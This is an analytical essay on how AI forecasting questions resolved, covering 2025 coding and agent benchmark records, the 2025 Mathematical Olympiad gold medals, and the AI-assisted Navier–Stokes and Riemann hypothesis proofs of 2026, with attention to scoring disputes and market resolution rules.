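Models from three laboratories set the final records, and their scores on SWE-bench Verified were close. ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* reports the top score, 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, while The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* gives 80.0% for GPT-5.2 and 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. If Anthropic had waited until January to release its model, the answer would have been less than a percentage point lower.

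The models were also similar in overall strength. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* compares them on an index that combines results from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scores 155, Google's model from 18 November 153 and Anthropic's from 24 November 152. The index had been rising by about 15.5 points a year, so the three-point range equals about ten weeks of progress. The three companies were improving at nearly the same pace, and all of them were selling reasoning models by then.

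The five results still aren't independent. Claude Opus 4.5 set two of the records and contributed to a third, and Epoch AI says that scores on these benchmarks are correlated. But timing mattered less here than it did for Minerva, which would have missed its deadline if it had come a day later. The o3 announcement greatly affected what people forecast for FrontierMath, but if OpenAI had made it a month later, the scores a year on would have been little different.

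The OSWorld record depended on more than the underlying models. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the company Simular achieved it. Their agent is software that lets a language model see a screen, click, type and write short programs. It attempts each task ten times, five with GPT-5 and five with Claude Opus 4.5. Claude then summarises what each attempt changed on the computer, and GPT-5 compares the summaries and picks one attempt to submit.

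| System | Score on OSWorld |
|---|---|
| Simular's older agent with GPT-5 | 48.8% |
| New agent with o3, one attempt | 61.1% |
| New agent with GPT-5, one attempt | 62.6% |
| New agent with GPT-5, best of ten as judged by a model | 69.9% |
| New agent with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, ten attempts in all | 72.6% |

Replacing o3 with GPT-5 added 1.5 points, while improving the software around GPT-5 added almost 14. With the new agent, o3 alone would have passed the survey's median forecast of 60%. Someone who foresaw o3's abilities perfectly in December 2024 could still have forecast too low a score on OSWorld, because the score also depended on having an agent that used the model well.

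Simular (2025) announced the 72.6% on 16 December as the first score above the human baseline of 72.36%. The margin is less than one task out of 361, so it is better to describe the two as equal. The announcement came so late that Epoch AI's review first gave the result as 66.3% and had to correct it.

### Disputes over what to count

AI Digest refused to count o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified because, according to Binksmith and colleagues, OpenAI had allowed five attempts at each problem and counted the best. The benchmark grades solutions with hidden tests, which a working programmer couldn't use to choose between five drafts. A model with a 50% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. Epoch AI's review nevertheless lists 71.7% as the score after o3. The record rose by only 9 points in 2025 if measured from that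 score, but by 19 if measured from the 62% that AI Digest accepted at the end of 2024.

The rule against several attempts did not exclude Simular. Its agent also made ten attempts, but the model that chose between them had no access to the official marks. This is like a person trying several approaches and submitting the one that looks best.

Repeated attempts were acceptable on RE-Bench because an engineer can usually measure the result, such as how fast a program runs, and keep the best version. Google DeepMind ran Gemini 3 Pro on each task 16 times, for two hours each time, and took the highest score. For the one task that hides the score from the model, it used the average. It also left out two of the seven tasks because they required internet access. For all seven to average the forecast value of 1.1, those two would have had to average about 1.0, and nobody knows whether they would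 have. Other models might have beaten Gemini's 1.13 if someone had tested them.

The disputed FrontierMath score for o3, about 25%, came from OpenAI's own evaluation. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, got at most 18.7%. OpenAI had used an early set of 180 problems, according to systems-analysis.ru, while Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists 290 private problems in the set from February 2025. Computing power and the software around the model can also change a score.

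Traders on Manifold's second market argued about this after OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini. One said the score was more than double Epoch AI's figure and compared OpenAI's set-up to sitting a school exam with unlimited time. Another answered that letting a system think longer or compare its own attempts is fair if it never sees the correct answer. The second trader's argument is better for a question about the best AI system, but the first trader is right that scores from different set-ups don't show how fast models are improving.

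The difference between the tests could explain much of the survey respondents' error. They saw a starting score from OpenAI's evaluation, but AI Digest took the final score from Epoch AI's. In Epoch AI's tests, the record rose by 22 points, from o3's 18.7% to 40.7%. The people who answered after the announcement expected a gain of 21 or 27 points over o3's 24%, depending on how one reads Epoch AI's "10%". Epoch AI's review suggests that they gave o3 slightly too much weight, and that its writer made the same mistake in predicting in May 2025 that the record would clearly pass 50%.

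By December the two sources gave nearly the same score. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 with cutting-edge math capabilities* (2025) reports that OpenAI's own test produced a score of 40.3%, less than half a point from Epoch AI's result.

There was also a conflict of interest, because OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath and could see all but 50 of the problems, with their solutions. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported that, on a harder set of 48 problems, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 that it couldn't. The hidden problems may have been easier, but the result gives no sign that access helped.

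OSWorld's developers revised most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web pages, which can change. One trader on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* compared systems that had scores on both versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 26–28% to about 36%, while an OpenAI agent fell from 36% to about 31% with the same number of steps. It is therefore unclear exactly how much of the 48-point rise comes from better systems. Eli Lifland, who ruled on the survey's questions, initially wanted to estimate a score on the original version or cancel the question, but eventually accepted a result from after the revision.

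### Errors in the survey's own figures

A wrong reference score can mislead every respondent at once. AI Digest gave the Cybench record as 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for o1. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points. Adding that rise to 45% would have produced a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

Something similar happened with a question about the combined annualised revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. AI Digest's survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure. The same multiple of Epoch AI's figure is about $22 billion, so the outdated number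 explains perhaps two-fifths of the error, and the rest came from underestimating growth.

### Credible intervals and timelines

Respondents could also give an 80% credible interval for each answer. Epoch AI counted how many of the valid ones contained the result.

| Question | Valid intervals | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
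| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Combined revenue | 111 | 57.7% |
| Public concern about technology | 111 | 73.0% |

Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the intervals contained the answer, which is almost exactly the share that should have. The OSWorld share may be based on the earlier result of 66.3%. Fewer than half of the people who answered each question gave a valid interval, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. The 684 benchmark intervals also concern only five results, so if Anthropic had not published its Cybench score, up to 130 of them would have been checked against a different answer.

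The survey also asked when respondents expected AI to outperform people at every task. Those who said 2030 or earlier generally gave higher benchmark forecasts, but they scored about the same as everyone else. Their mean score on the five benchmarks was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for people who expected it later, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. A gap at least this large would arise about 39% of the time if the groups did not differ (p = 0.39). Neither high nor low forecasts had a consistent advantage, because the SWE-bench Verified result was below the median forecast while the Cybench and OSWorld results were well above it.

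## The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad gold medals

Since at least 2021, forecasters had been asking when an AI system would score well enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school-age mathematicians. Two systems did so in July 2025, within three days of each other. Metaculus, the prediction markets Manifold and Polymarket, and the 2022 tournament all had questions about this, and there was at least one private bet on it. Their rules differed, so the same result met the conditions of some but not others.

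### Silver, gold and perfect scores

Contestants try to solve six problems, worth seven points each, over two days, with four and a half hours each day. They must write full proofs. About 8% win gold, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025).

In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. They were further from a human gold than their score suggests, because experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and the systems needed two to three days of computation.

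OpenAI announced on 19 July 2025 that an experimental reasoning model had solved five of that year's Olympiad problems and scored 35 out of 42. According to the announcement, quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in natural language, within the human time limits and without tools or internet access. Three former medallists marked each proof and had to agree on the score.

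On 21 July, Google DeepMind announced the same score for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which also worked in natural language and within the time limit. IMO coordinators marked its proofs. Neither system solved the sixth problem. Both scored exactly the gold cut-off of 35, so either would have missed gold with one point fewer.

A year later, AI systems got perfect scores. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that a model from the Chinese social-media company RedNote scored all 42 points. Huawei also announced a perfect score, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), while only seven of the 666 human contestants got one. An investor privately gave the problems to four other models, including one each from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported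 that all four scored 42.

### The same question on many sites

Metaculus opened the question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* in March 2021. Late that year, the crowd's median forecast was 2039, with about an 8% chance of success by 2025. By autumn 2024, after DeepMind's silver-medal result, the median had moved about thirteen years earlier, to July 2026, and half of the crowd's probability lay between March 2025 and October 2028.

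The gold medals hardly changed the estimate, which was 21 June 2026 just before the 2025 contest and 15 August 2026 at a later check. Neither winning system was open source, so neither counted as a success for this question.

Prices on Manifold moved much more. Its main market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, followed a disagreement between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known AI risk researchers. It opened in early 2022, when one trader bet the price down from 58% to 40%. The price reached about 85% around the start of 2025 but had fallen to 45% shortly before the contest. It jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and the market resolved "yes" once Christiano confirmed the result.

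Someone who forecast 85% in January and never updated it would have a log score of −0.16, compared with −0.80 for someone who matched the 45% in July. The July traders did worse despite having six more months of information. One result can't show whether the January traders had better judgement or were lucky.

Other markets had slightly different criteria. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* covered only the 2025 contest. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* excluded private models, and *Will an AI score 1st place on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025* required a system to match the best human. Polymarket's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* relied on the organisers of two AI challenges to decide whether a system had won.

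| Question | Main condition | Forecast before the result | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, Christiano and Yudkowsky | AI built before the contest | 45% | Resolved yes |
| Manifold, gold in 2025 | Result reported within a month | 52% | Condition met |
| Manifold, public model | Anyone could use the AI before the contest | Not known | Resolved no |
| Manifold, first place | Score at least equal to the top human's | 11% | Not met, as five people scored 42 |
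| Polymarket | Win under either challenge's rules | Not known | "Yes" fell to 0.1 cents on the dollar |
| Metaculus, open-source AI | Open-source system | Median of June 2026 | Still open after the 2025 golds |

Suppose that two people had forecast gold on five sites with identical rules, one always giving 8% and the other always 16%. The second person's total log score would be higher by 5 × ln 2, or about 3.5. Because the same marks on the same proofs would have settled all five questions, that lead would be evidence of only 2 to 1 in favour of the second person, compared with 32 to 1 if the questions had been independent. The same result also tested the forecasts from the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters gave gold 2.3% and experts gave it 8.6%.

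The actual rules also tested how carefully people read them. If Polymarket's question counts as a "no", a forecaster who gave 60% to each of the first five questions in the table would score −3.8. Another who gave 60% to the first two but 10% to the other three would score −1.3. Both could have given an AI the same chance of reaching 35 points.

### What each question required

The two challenges named in Polymarket's rules required different kinds of proof. Under the IMO Grand Challenge's proposed rules, the AI would receive each problem in Lean and return a proof that Lean could check. The AIMO Prize, a $10 million fund to encourage open development, requires systems to read the problems as people do and write proofs people can read. Developers must also share their models publicly and enter an AIMO-approved competition. OpenAI and DeepMind didn't fit the IMO Grand Challenge because they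 used natural language, or the AIMO Prize because their models were private.

Traders had put about $1 million into a market with a simple title, and many may have thought they were betting on AI's mathematical ability. Polymarket ran the question again for 2026 under the same rules. In mid-2026, "yes" in *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* cost only 82 cents, although two laboratories had already reached gold. Only about $6,000 had been traded, but the discount probably had more to do with the rules than with doubts about what AI could do.

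Forecasters on Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) also had to account for the AIMO conditions. Shortly before the 2025 contest, they gave the prize a 17% chance of being won that year, 32% in 2026, 24% in 2027 and 36% in 2028 or later. These add up to about 109%, but the prize can be won only once, so at least one figure was too high.

The creator of the market on public models resolved it "no" on 29 July because no public model had come close to gold on MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions. Traders wondered whether better prompts might get one of those models to gold. The creator promised to pay "yes" bettors twice their lost winnings if one prompting method reached gold on the 2025 problems and then gold or near-gold in 2026 with the same models. The 2026 condition addressed the risk that a prompt written after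 the 2025 solutions were public might contain hints, since those hints would not help on new problems.

After OpenAI announced o3, traders in Christiano's market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, debated whether a gold score on the 2024 problems would count. One thought it should if OpenAI could confirm that the model had never seen them. Another pointed out that the bet required an AI built before the contest. Christiano agreed with the second and said he would judge only the 2025 Olympiad. He would have put the chance of gold at 10% instead of 8% if laboratories had been allowed to attempt the 2025 problems until December.

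A similar question about the informatics Olympiad seems to have been more lenient. *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022) resolved on 3 February 2025. The contest takes place in the summer, so a result on past problems must have counted. The crowd had estimated 28 November.

Official marking mattered less than the publicity suggested. Google DeepMind described its result as officially graded, but *IMO 2025* (2025), an account of the contest, calls such descriptions misrepresentations at best, because consulting a few coordinators is different from marking through channels that all the officials endorse. Luong and Lockhart acknowledge that the IMO checked the answers but did not validate the system behind them. Christiano had already said he would accept a laboratory's own marking if it looked defensible, so OpenAI's result could satisfy the bet without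 official involvement.

Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* raises the familiar objection that models can write many solutions and submit the best. Christiano's rules allowed this if the system chose the solution itself within the time limit, but they didn't allow a company to run a hundred full attempts and report whichever won gold.

### Two laboratories at once

Two companies succeeded, so the main forecasting questions would have resolved the same way even if one of them had not taken part. This suggests that several laboratories were close to the same advance, whereas a single success might have depended on one team's good idea or good luck.

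The two methods were also similar. Both systems were reasoning models, like o3, and both companies let them do a lot of computing on each problem. DeepMind's system explored several solutions at once, and its developers gave it a collection of good solutions and some general advice on Olympiad problems. According to a statement in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), OpenAI said it had also trained its model on carefully selected mathematics but had not let it look up material during the test. So the two golds are closer to one method reached in parallel than to two independent discoveries.

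Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes a team of three who reached gold in two months. DeepMind credited well over a hundred people for its result. If three people could reach gold that quickly, most of what they needed probably existed already. Yet the result surprised many OpenAI researchers, so even some people with access to unpublished work did not expect it.

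The two companies' systems could have earned identical scores even if one was noticeably more capable. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything a system had managed. Any system with an ability between those two levels would have scored about 35. If the paper had contained two very hard problems, both systems would probably have missed gold and every market would have resolved "no". The organisers' choice of problems also affected all the forecasts at once, and nobody could have predicted it from progress in AI.

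*LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* argued afterwards that a simple trend had pointed to gold. METR, a research group, measures how long a task can take a skilled person before AI becomes unreliable at it. OpenAI's o3 succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 20 minutes. The argument assumes that this length doubles every three months in mathematics, and allows nine months of progress, including the lag between a laboratory's private and public models. Three doublings give 160 minutes, well above the 90 minutes a contestant has per problem.

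The result depends heavily on the doubling time. With a doubling time of four months, it is 20 × 2<sup>9/4</sup>, or 95 minutes, which barely passes. With six months, it is 57 minutes, which fails. Someone replied that such assumptions are easy to adjust once the result is known. The calculation makes gold look plausible, but so did Manifold's prices of around 50%. Gold surprised people who had forecast in 2021 or 2022 much more than it surprised those following the subject in 2025.

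### Christiano's 8% and Yudkowsky's 16%

Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded the two forecasts and said in advance how much the result should count. Christiano gave less than 8% to an AI winning gold by the 2025 contest, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Treating both figures as exact, the likelihood ratio after a gold is

$$\frac{P(\text{gold}\mid\text{Yudkowsky})}{P(\text{gold}\mid\text{Christiano})} = \frac{0.16}{0.08} = 2$$

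A ratio of 2 is one bit of evidence. Someone who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally should now give Yudkowsky's view a weight of 67%, and someone who had been 90% confident in Christiano's view should still be 82% confident in it. Without a gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, which is about an eighth of a bit.

Even a ratio of 2 may be too high. One reader, who would have changed the two men's relative weight by about 5%, objected that neither had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely accepted this. The bet compared a few hours of thought by each of them, but people wanted to compare their broader views of how AI develops.

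The ratio also depends on which date's forecasts one uses. Christiano's earlier estimate of 4% would have made the ratio 4. He doubled that estimate within days, without any news about AI, after he found from past Olympiad papers that in some years a contestant could win gold by solving only four problems. Yudkowsky had said "at least" 16%, and Christiano invited him to name a higher number to earn more credit. If Yudkowsky had said 30%, the ratio would have been 3.75.

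Christiano's reasons were partly right. He had thought that a traditional theorem prover might win gold in a year with suitable problems, which resembles what DeepMind nearly did in 2024. He did not expect a language model to solve hard combinatorics problems, and in 2025 both models failed on the sixth problem, which was a hard combinatorics problem. He had separately estimated a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. But he had underestimated the chance that a language model would win gold without solving that problem, and in 2025 he wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations.

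A gold medal could change his view of AI more than it changed anyone's view of the two forecasters. In 2022 he wrote that a gold might raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, with a somewhat smaller increase if the AI could not solve the hardest problems.

Before the result, the bet could be expected to provide very little evidence about who was the better forecaster. If Yudkowsky's 16% was correct, the bet had a 16% chance of providing one bit of evidence in his favor and an 84% chance of providing 0.13 bits against him, an average gain of 0.05 bits. At that rate, it would take about a hundred independent bets to expect evidence of 32 to 1 in his favor. Christiano wanted a larger set of bets, but he and Yudkowsky had not managed to agree on any others.

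## The Millennium Prize proofs of 2026

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous mathematical problems. By the summer of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Two more were solved that autumn, with AI doing much of the work on both. More than a dozen forecasting questions concerned this kind of event, but hardly any resolved when it happened, because most also require a journal or the Clay Institute to accept the proof.

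### What the proofs show, and who found them

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the prize problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. The official statement has four versions. Proving A or B would show that it does, and proving C or D would show that it can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, proves C and D. It shows that a fluid that starts at rest, with only a smooth force acting on it, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

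The company's staff started training a new model on 28 August. On 1 September they heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones, with separate groups of agents trying each version of Navier–Stokes. About a hundred agents soon settled a similar question for fluids without viscosity. The staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that result. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start, and another model took 17 hours to translate it into Lean.

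The rumour was exaggerated. It concerned Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They had solved a version of the problem without viscosity, but not Navier–Stokes itself.

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Anthropic's model Claude for about six weeks. According to his announcement, he wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the matching situation for the real problem. Claude then did much of the technical work and suggested at least one crucial step that he had not foreseen. Some of the argument lies outside his expertise, and he had to paraphrase Claude's summary of it.

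Alpöge published only the Lean code for the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, because the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports four separate checks of all 175,187 files, none of which found an error. The organisers of Lean and its mathematical library declared full confidence in the proof the next day, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). People still can't read the proof in the ordinary way. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with three AI models, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it doesn't prove.

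Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao reported that month. A force of zero is a smooth force, so this stronger result should settle the same prize problem again.

### What the expert panel expected

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In August and September 2025, it asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports expert medians of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was 20.5%, and their medians for the other dates were also close to the experts'.

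The experts disagreed widely around these medians. A quarter of them gave at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the middle half of the answers ran from 30% to 81%. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who run the panel, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts across all the panel's questions.

The optimists often cited that summer's Olympiad golds and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had suggested in January 2025 that his company might be a year or eighteen months from solving one of the problems. The press later identified that problem as Navier–Stokes. The pessimists replied that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas Millennium problems can take whole careers. One of them quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June that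 AI was very far from having anything serious to contribute.

The resolution criteria make the figures harder to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* is an interview with Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP. He understood "solved" to mean that the Clay Institute had declared the problem solved. The institute's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. For the Poincaré conjecture, the process took seven years. The 2027 question could therefore resolve "yes" only if someone had published a solution by the end of 2025. Mayland gave probabilities of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

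The median expert's 10% for 2027 makes little sense on this reading, so many of the experts probably had not applied the two-year rule. If they were estimating the chance of a proof by the end of 2027, they gave 10% to something that happened more than a year before the deadline. Yet the question will now almost certainly resolve "no", and they will get a log score of −0.11, a small loss. Mayland, who had read the rules, will get −0.02.

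The 20% forecast for 2030 is even harder to judge. Someone who saw a 50% chance of a proof by 2028, and a 40% chance that the Clay Institute would then act in time, would have answered 20%. Someone who thought a proof unlikely and ignored the delay could have given the same answer, even though the first person would have been much closer to the truth about AI.

### Metaculus and Manifold

The strictest of several Metaculus questions on the subject, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. In January 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave a 39.3% chance that this would happen before 2030. By June 2026 the chance had fallen to 26.5%, and the median had moved two years later, to December 2035. In the meantime AI had won Olympiad gold and, as Fortune (2026) reported, an OpenAI model had disproved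 an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. Only 14 people had answered at the first date and 17 at the second, so a few newcomers could explain the change. The June forecast was still poor, given that OpenAI's proof came about three months later.

In November 2025, a larger crowd of 230 forecasters gave a 38% chance on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, which did not mention AI in its title, stood at 58% when forecasting closed, some time before January 2025. That is hard to reconcile with another Metaculus question, on when the next problem would be solved, where forecasters in November 2025 gave only a 25% chance of a solution by October 2028.

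Manifold had several markets with different deadlines. *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31% in July 2025, and *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?* stood at 50% in February 2026. Both require a peer-reviewed paper or the Clay Institute's acceptance, and neither allows people to contribute mathematical insight. *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?*, which stood at 39% in May 2025, requires both a peer-reviewed paper and general acceptance by mathematicians, but allows people to contribute as long as the AI is the principal solver.

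Two almost identical markets show how noisy such prices are. In July 2025 Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave 31% to the years 2025 to 2029. Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, whose title differs only in capitalization, gave them 55%. The first dates a solution by its preprint and the second by its later peer-reviewed paper, so the second price should have been lower. If both resolve to those years, someone who copied the second price will score ln(0.55/0.31), or 0.57, higher on a log score than someone who copied the first, without any more insight into mathematics or AI.

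Other markets named a problem or a company. Manifold's *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* stood at 13% in March 2026. A Navier-Stokes result did come, but from a different laboratory. In February 2026, Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* gave 75% to no proof, 20% to people and AI together, 3% to AI alone and 1.7% to people alone. In April, another Manifold market gave a 3% chance that OpenAI would be the first to prove the Riemann hypothesis before 2027. One commenter put the chance for 2026 below one in 100,000. A competitor of OpenAI proved it within eight months, which suggests that the commenter was far too confident.

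Some earlier questions had expired before the proofs appeared. Manifold's *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems* had a deadline of June 2025 and resolved "no". Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* had nearly the same deadline, and forecasters had given it a 0.8% chance. They were right that it wouldn't happen in time, but the proofs came only about fourteen months after the deadline.

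### How the wording decides what counts

The conditions in these questions fall into a few types, and the two proofs meet some of them much more clearly than others.

| Condition | Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| AI assisted substantially | Yes | Yes |
| AI was the main solver | Yes, on OpenAI's account | Arguable |
| People added no mathematical insight | Disputed | No |
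| A peer-reviewed journal published the proof | Apparently not by early December | No, and no complete readable paper exists |
| The Clay Institute accepted the proof | No | No |

LEAP counts AI assistance as substantial if five specialists would agree that AI's part was original, important and probably impossible to produce otherwise. Both results ought to pass, though a sceptic could say that people would eventually have found the Navier–Stokes proof without AI.

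It is less clear whether the AI worked independently. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as autonomous, but also as working under the direction of mathematicians. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the proof as the joint output of mathematicians and AI, and as following a strategy closely related to one that Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested. Borrowing from published work shouldn't disqualify an AI, since human mathematicians do it too. The staff's role in combining ideas from different groups of agents is harder to judge, because the agents produced the ideas but the staff decided when to combine them. Most judges would probably accept this, but Manifold's rule is strict enough that someone could object. One comment under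 the 2035 market explains that a person "cannot provide any part of the solution."

Training data is also a problem. The Manifold rules for 2030 and 2035 let developers choose publicly available data. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's products in their research, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the worry that researchers can't safely work on unpublished discoveries with such tools. OpenAI denies seeing their work. It considers it unlikely that anonymised data about their usage contributed, but concedes that it cannot rule this out. If such data did contribute, a strict judge could say that the model had learned from private data.

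| Question | Last forecast before September 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP, by 2027 | 10% (experts) | The Clay Institute's two-year wait all but rules out "yes" |
| LEAP, by 2030 | 20% (experts), 20.5% (superforecasters) | Open, waiting for publication and the Clay Institute |
| LEAP, by 2040 | 60% (experts) | Open, and very likely "yes" |
| Metaculus, independent AI | 26.5% before 2030 | No journal paper yet, and independence is arguable |
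| isinlor, next problem solved by AI | 38% | Depends on who gets the credit for Navier–Stokes |
| Metaculus, any solution before 2028 | 58% | Cannot be "yes" if the Clay Institute must accept it first |
| Manifold, before 2030 | 31% | No journal paper yet |
| Manifold, before 2032 | 39% | No journal paper yet |
| Manifold, before 2035 | 50% | No journal paper yet |
| Manifold, Riemann by 2028 | 20% (people and AI), 3% (AI alone) | No journal paper yet |
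| Manifold, OpenAI first to prove Riemann | 3% | "Yes" became impossible on 20 November |
| Manifold, Google DeepMind and Navier–Stokes | 13% | "Yes" needs a paper by the end of December |

Unlike the other markets, the one on OpenAI and the Riemann hypothesis required only a public release, provided that the proof later held up. If Alpöge had worked for OpenAI, an event given a 3% chance would have happened on the day of his announcement, while the market on the Riemann hypothesis by 2028 would still have depended on the referees' review.

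Many of these questions next depend on the same event, a journal's decision. If a journal accepts OpenAI's paper in 2027, the Metaculus question on independent AI and several Manifold markets could all resolve within days. If referees take until 2030, the market with the 2030 deadline may resolve No while those for 2032 and 2035 resolve Yes, and the twin markets on the year may resolve differently for the same proof. Forecasters who focused on AI will share a leaderboard with those who focused on academic publishing.

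OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize, but that needn't delay the resolution of the LEAP questions. Perelman refused the money for the Poincaré conjecture (Daily Baltic, *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed*, 2026), and the Clay Institute still recognised his solution. Time may be more of an obstacle. If a journal published the Navier–Stokes proof in early 2027 and the Clay Institute took seven years to decide, as it did with Perelman's, the decision would come in 2034, too late for the 2030 question but well in time for the 2040 one.

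Bad luck with the date explains very little. OpenAI did not narrowly meet the deadline for any question still open in September, whereas Google did with Minerva. If OpenAI had never heard the rumour and had started three months later, almost every row of the table would be the same.

### Whether the second proof was a second surprise

Most of the questions require at least one solution, so for them the Riemann proof is mainly a backup in case OpenAI's result fails some condition. It isn't a very good backup for the strictest questions, because Alpöge contributed more of the mathematics. The proof matters mainly for questions that name the Riemann hypothesis and for what people should have believed by November.

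Two companies produced the proofs with different models, in distant branches of mathematics. One proof took a huge number of agents four days, and the other took an expert and an AI about six weeks. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that the second result was a better test because people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as the problem whose solution would be a warning. A sceptic could still dismiss the earlier results as AI solving famous problems that happened to suit it.

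Yet each proof helped cause the other. The rumour about Alpöge and Buckmaster started OpenAI's effort. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof begins on 6 October with an argument that, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI announced that day. Alpöge recognised it as part of a method he could extend, and he might have needed much longer without OpenAI's publications.

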